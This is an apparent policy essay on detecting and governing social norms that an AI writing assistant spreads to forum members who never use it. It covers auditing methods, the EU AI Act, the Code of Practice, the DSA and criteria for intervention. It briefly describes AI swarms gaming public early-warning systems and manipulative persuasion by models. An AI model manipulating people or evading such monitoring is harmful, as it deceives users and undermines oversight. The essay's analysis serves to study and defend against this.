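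When the assistant's developer and the forum platform hold separate records, someone has to combine them. Comparing totals for each forum would protect privacy best, but totals often can't show whether the people rebuking others use the assistant themselves. Suppose the developer reports that 100 members of a forum use the assistant, and the platform reports that 100 members have rebuked someone. The rebukers could all be users, or most of them could be people who have never used the assistant. An auditor could be sure that some rebukers were non-users only if there were more rebukers than users. If there were 150 rebukers and 100 users, for example, at least 50 of the rebukers would have to be non-users.

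A trusted intermediary, such as a university, could get a better answer by matching accounts. The developer and the platform would use the same secret key to turn email addresses into codes, and each would send its list of codes to the intermediary, which would not have the key. The platform would also mark which members had rebuked someone. The intermediary would match the lists, delete them and publish only the totals:

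- users who rebuked someone = 20 of 100
- other members who rebuked someone = 80 of 900

It could make individuals harder to identify by withholding very small totals and adding a small random error to the rest. Researchers could then combine these totals with average survey answers for the same forum and month.

The totals would still contain mistakes. If 30% of users had signed up to the two services with different addresses, the intermediary would count six of the 20 users as non-users and report 86 non-users instead of 80. Some real non-users may also get the same advice from another chatbot. The totals also would not show that the assistant caused the rebukes, so the method would work best if the developer had released the assistant to forums in random order.

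Schroeder and colleagues propose another use of combined data, in which optional "AI shields" would label posts likely to come from swarms and anonymised user feedback would form a public early-warning system. They warn that swarms could corrupt this system by approving their own propaganda and reporting their opponents. Totals from company records would be harder for outsiders to corrupt, but the companies might have reasons to report them selectively, so an independent auditor would need to check a sample.

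### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour substantially, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies even if the developer did not intend the distortion. According to the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, it also applies when the person harmed is not the person whose behaviour the system distorted. A companion chatbot could fall under the ban if it manipulated a user into hurting someone else.

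The Act also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. For this second ban, the Commission says that harm to people the system did not affect directly should also count. Its example is a chatbot that spreads hate speech among vulnerable groups, which could lead to violence against others.

The law can therefore protect people who have never used the system, but apparently only if they are harmed by someone the system manipulated or exploited. A forum member who starts citing sources after a rebuke is responding to another person, so her change of habit alone would probably not count as distortion by the assistant. The Commission also excludes harm from outside factors that the developer could neither control nor reasonably foresee. A developer could invoke this exclusion if its assistant's influence reached the harmed person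 through a chain of five corrections, but the argument weakens as research makes such chains easier to foresee.

The ban would not cover an open hint about sources in any case, because such a hint is not a manipulative technique and losing some newcomers is unlikely to count legally as significant harm.

### Harmful manipulation in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks for every such model: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. A plan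 to change what a whole country considers proper could meet this definition, but a hint that a developer added as a courtesy and that spread by accident probably would not.

Signatories must also look for other risks to society as a whole. They should consider features such as chain reactions and changes that are hard to reverse, and a norm that has passed its tipping point could have both. After releasing a model, they must gather information about its effects, with suggested methods such as monitoring public forums, talking to affected groups and analysing logs in ways that protect privacy. A developer could use these methods to track a norm as it spreads to people who don't use its model, but they are only examples, and the Code does not specifically call for this.

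The Code may be more useful to an auditor for the records it creates. Signatories report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. They describe each model's versions, the principles it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). If a developer had told its model to promote a rule, the report might show this. But a small company that builds a writing assistant on someone else's model adds its own instructions, which the model developer's report wouldn't necessarily include.

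Monitoring so far seems to focus on users. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in July 2026, the AI Office explained to signatories how analysing the use of released models could help them assess systemic risks. This analysis could show that an assistant often recommends sources, but not that its users' colleagues have started demanding them.

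### Developers test persuasion, not how it spreads

For harmful manipulation, the Code requires signatories to define levels of risk in terms of a model's capabilities, though they may also consider other factors. This draws attention to how well a model persuades the person it is talking to. But a model that persuades 1% of its 100 million users changes a million minds, while one that persuades half of its 1,000 users changes 500, and the first could score much lower on a test of persuasion.

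Developers' own tests have a similar focus. In early 2025, OpenAI tested whether its models could talk another AI model into donating money or saying a secret word. That April, it stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under its main safety framework, choosing to handle it through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. In 2026, it reported experiments in which people discussed topics such as public policy, finance and health with a model. The researchers recorded whether the model used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed.

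These tests measure direct influence. None appears to measure whether participants later pressed their new views on friends or colleagues, or whether those people then pressed them on others. The tests also mainly measure changes in people's own beliefs and choices, not in what they think others expect.

Developers could adapt existing group experiments to fill this gap. In one that Christakis describes, 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited everybody, and more than 60% did so at first. When the researchers added a few bots that contributed nothing, which players thought were people, the groups eventually stopped cooperating altogether. Cooperative bots had the opposite effect. Before release, a developer could put its model in groups like these, then remove it and replace the members one by one, as in the tile experiment. In 2023, Christakis called on governments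 to provide for more safety testing of AI's social effects, but did not specify a test.

### A law that will cover both a chatbot and a forum site

The Digital Services Act (DSA) comes closest to covering indirect influence because it requires the largest online services to assess risks to society as well as to their users. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine and Reddit as a very large platform (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Each had declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. By January 2027, they must start assessing and reducing systemic risks to fundamental rights, elections, public security, minors, and users' physical and mental well-being, among other duties.

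These risks can include effects on people who never used the service. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that they also cover media pluralism. AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's data-access rules to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites. A publisher can lose readers this way without using the feature itself. A change in norms could also count as a risk if rebukes were driving people out of political debate, but a new habit of citing sources would be hard to connect with any of the listed risks.

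It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a system related to search. Covering the chat function matters because people are more likely to pick up ideas about good manners from a conversation than from a list of search results.

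The DSA also lets researchers request non-public data from companies, under rules that took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025). Researchers apply to a national regulator through an EU portal and must show that they meet the legal conditions, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. For publicly accessible data, researchers must instead be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data, and request only what they need to study systemic risks (European Commission, 2025).

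Once both companies' duties apply, a researcher could in principle request totals from ChatGPT's usage records and Reddit's removed comments for the same study. She would have to explain why a change in manners might pose a systemic risk, get figures that cover the same communities and months, and survey members herself. The request process is still developing, and Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting the Commission and national regulators held with the largest services to support the first requests.

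Wachter and colleagues argue that neither the AI Act nor the DSA directly addresses the subtle ways AI shapes opinions by drafting and editing posts. This seems right, although the DSA's categories are broad enough to include some serious cases. The forum's writing assistant would escape the strictest duties simply because its maker is small. Only the 100 forum members who use it would count as its users, even if all 1,000 members adopted its rule.

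### When does influence call for action?

An auditor who finds that AI has changed a norm must still decide whether anyone should act. The European Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by considering whether the influence is hidden, who benefits from it, and whether people are aware of it and free to refuse. It judges harm partly by its severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether the effects last. The Commission developed these tests for AI systems that influence people directly, but they also work for norms if the auditor applies them to everyone the norm affects.

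The table applies five criteria to two versions of the forum's assistant. In the first, the developer regards the hint about sources as a courtesy. In the second, the developer secretly hopes members will pay for its archive of sources.

| Criterion | Courtesy | Secret sales plan |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Users see the hint, but other members may not know about it | Nobody outside the company knows the hint's purpose |
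| Harm | Some newcomers leave | Some newcomers leave, and others pay to avoid rebukes |
| Developer's interest | Slight | Each new enforcer may bring in customers |
| Reversibility | Easy at first, hard once everyone expects sources | The same, with paid subscriptions as a further obstacle |
| Endorsement | Members might well keep the rule | Members might keep the rule but resent the sales plan |

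In the first version, it would probably be enough for the developer to tell the forum about the hint and let members discuss the rule. In the second, the developer should also reveal its motive and stop using the hint to sell the archive, even if few people have been harmed. Members can't take the developer's commercial interest into account unless they know about it.

Endorsement is the hardest criterion to apply because most members don't know where the rule came from. Researchers could randomly divide members into three groups and ask them anonymously whether the forum should keep the rule. They would tell the first group nothing about its origin, ask the second to imagine that it came from an AI assistant, and ask the third to imagine that it came from a moderator. If support in the three groups were 70%, 50% and 68%, members would evidently object to an AI origin in particular. They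 might have a good reason, such as not wanting a company to set their rules, or they might simply dislike chatbots, so researchers should also ask why.

A survey of a forum's current members would miss people the rule had driven away. Suppose 200 of the original 1,000 members have left, and only 10% of them would keep the rule, compared with 75% of the 800 who remain. Support among the original members is then (20 + 600) ÷ 1,000 = 62%, not 75%. The difference would be larger if more people had left.

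Reversibility affects when to act. Waiting for proof may mean waiting until the norm has passed its tipping point, but early warnings are often wrong. One solution is to require less evidence for cheaper steps. A step is worthwhile if the following holds:

- chance that the influence is real > cost of the step ÷ harm it would prevent

If a public notice imposes a burden of 1 unit and would prevent 10 units of harm, a 10% chance of that harm is enough to justify it. If withdrawing the assistant imposes a burden of 8 units and would prevent the same harm, the chance must exceed 80%. A single warning sign that is right a quarter of the time would justify the notice but not the withdrawal. Nobody can measure these burdens and harms precisely, but the comparison helps explain why an auditor need not choose between doing nothing and imposing a ban.

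Who is best placed to act also changes over time. While the norm depends on the assistant, the developer can remove the hint. Once members enforce the norm on each other, the moderators can do more by holding an anonymous vote, which would show whether most members privately dislike it.

### Don't books, laws and advertising do the same?

A popular etiquette book can change the behavior of people who have never read it, because its readers correct them. Laws and advertisements can have similar effects. It may seem unfair to investigate a chatbot for doing what authors and advertisers do every day.

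The objection is right that an AI origin alone is no reason to intervene. European law already distinguishes between methods of influence in older media. The Commission does not regard ordinary advertising as manipulative in itself, but EU law prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising. The five criteria could also apply to a publisher who secretly took money to recommend a product in an etiquette book.

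There are still reasons to watch AI more closely. Anyone can buy the book and compare its recommendations with the previous edition's. A chatbot gives advice in private and may tell different people different things, and its advice to all of them can change overnight. These differences justify keeping better records, but they don't make the resulting norms any worse.

### Some changes are welcome

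Checks could also discourage changes that most people would welcome. An assistant might make forum members more patient with newcomers, or help people who had been afraid to challenge a cruel custom. The Commission accepts that even subliminal techniques can be legitimate, as in a language-learning app whose users know about them and freely consent.

Consent is harder to obtain when influence spreads through enforcement. The forum's 100 users can accept the assistant's advice for themselves, but they can't accept it for the other 900. Yet requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost any new norm, whoever proposed it, and people rarely consent to the norms they grow up with. It seems more reasonable to require that members can find out where a rule came from and argue against it without being punished. If the assistant openly encouraged patience and members were happy with the result,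 an auditor would have no reason to interfere.

### Who watches people correct each other?

Detecting a new norm means observing how people criticise each other, and many would find that more intrusive than a record of which software they use. If members of a group knew that someone was counting their rebukes, they might stop writing them or move to private groups, which would change the norm the check was meant to measure.

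An auditor can limit the intrusion by collecting less. A random sample of 400 unsourced posts would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 10% in the share that drew a rebuke, since it would contain about eight rebuked posts at the old rate and about 40 at the new one. The auditor would not need members' names or private messages, and could delete the sample after counting. The Commission similarly warns that any monitoring for misuse by developers should not become general monitoring of the activities of organisations using their systems.

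Much norm enforcement happens in families, workplaces and private chats, where it is harder to check. Sampling these conversations without consent would be difficult to justify, even if the auditor published only totals. Volunteers could instead answer surveys about what others expect of them, but the surveys would miss some influence. Missing it is probably less harmful than giving developers or governments access to family arguments.

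### Officials could call any movement artificial

Governments might misuse these checks against people they dislike. Genuine campaigns can look coordinated, so if citizens began to criticise a law in similar words, an official could claim that AI had planted the idea and use that claim to justify ignoring or silencing them. A company could say the same about its customers' complaints. Schroeder and colleagues expect people to discredit opponents by calling them bots, and warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish selected platforms.

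They recommend judging accounts by whether they are authentic and independent, not by what they say. This would help with planted accounts, but a fair test of authenticity would clear the real people who spread a norm by enforcing it. Even if a chatbot first suggested the idea, the citizens who now hold it have their own reasons and the same right to be heard as anyone else.

Any action should therefore target what a developer or secret operator did, and never restrict people for enforcing or defending a norm. Independent researchers should carry out the checks, publish how often their methods raise false alarms, and apply them both to movements the government supports and to those it opposes. Without these limits, a government that relied on one warning sign could wrongly accuse many communities of being steered by AI.
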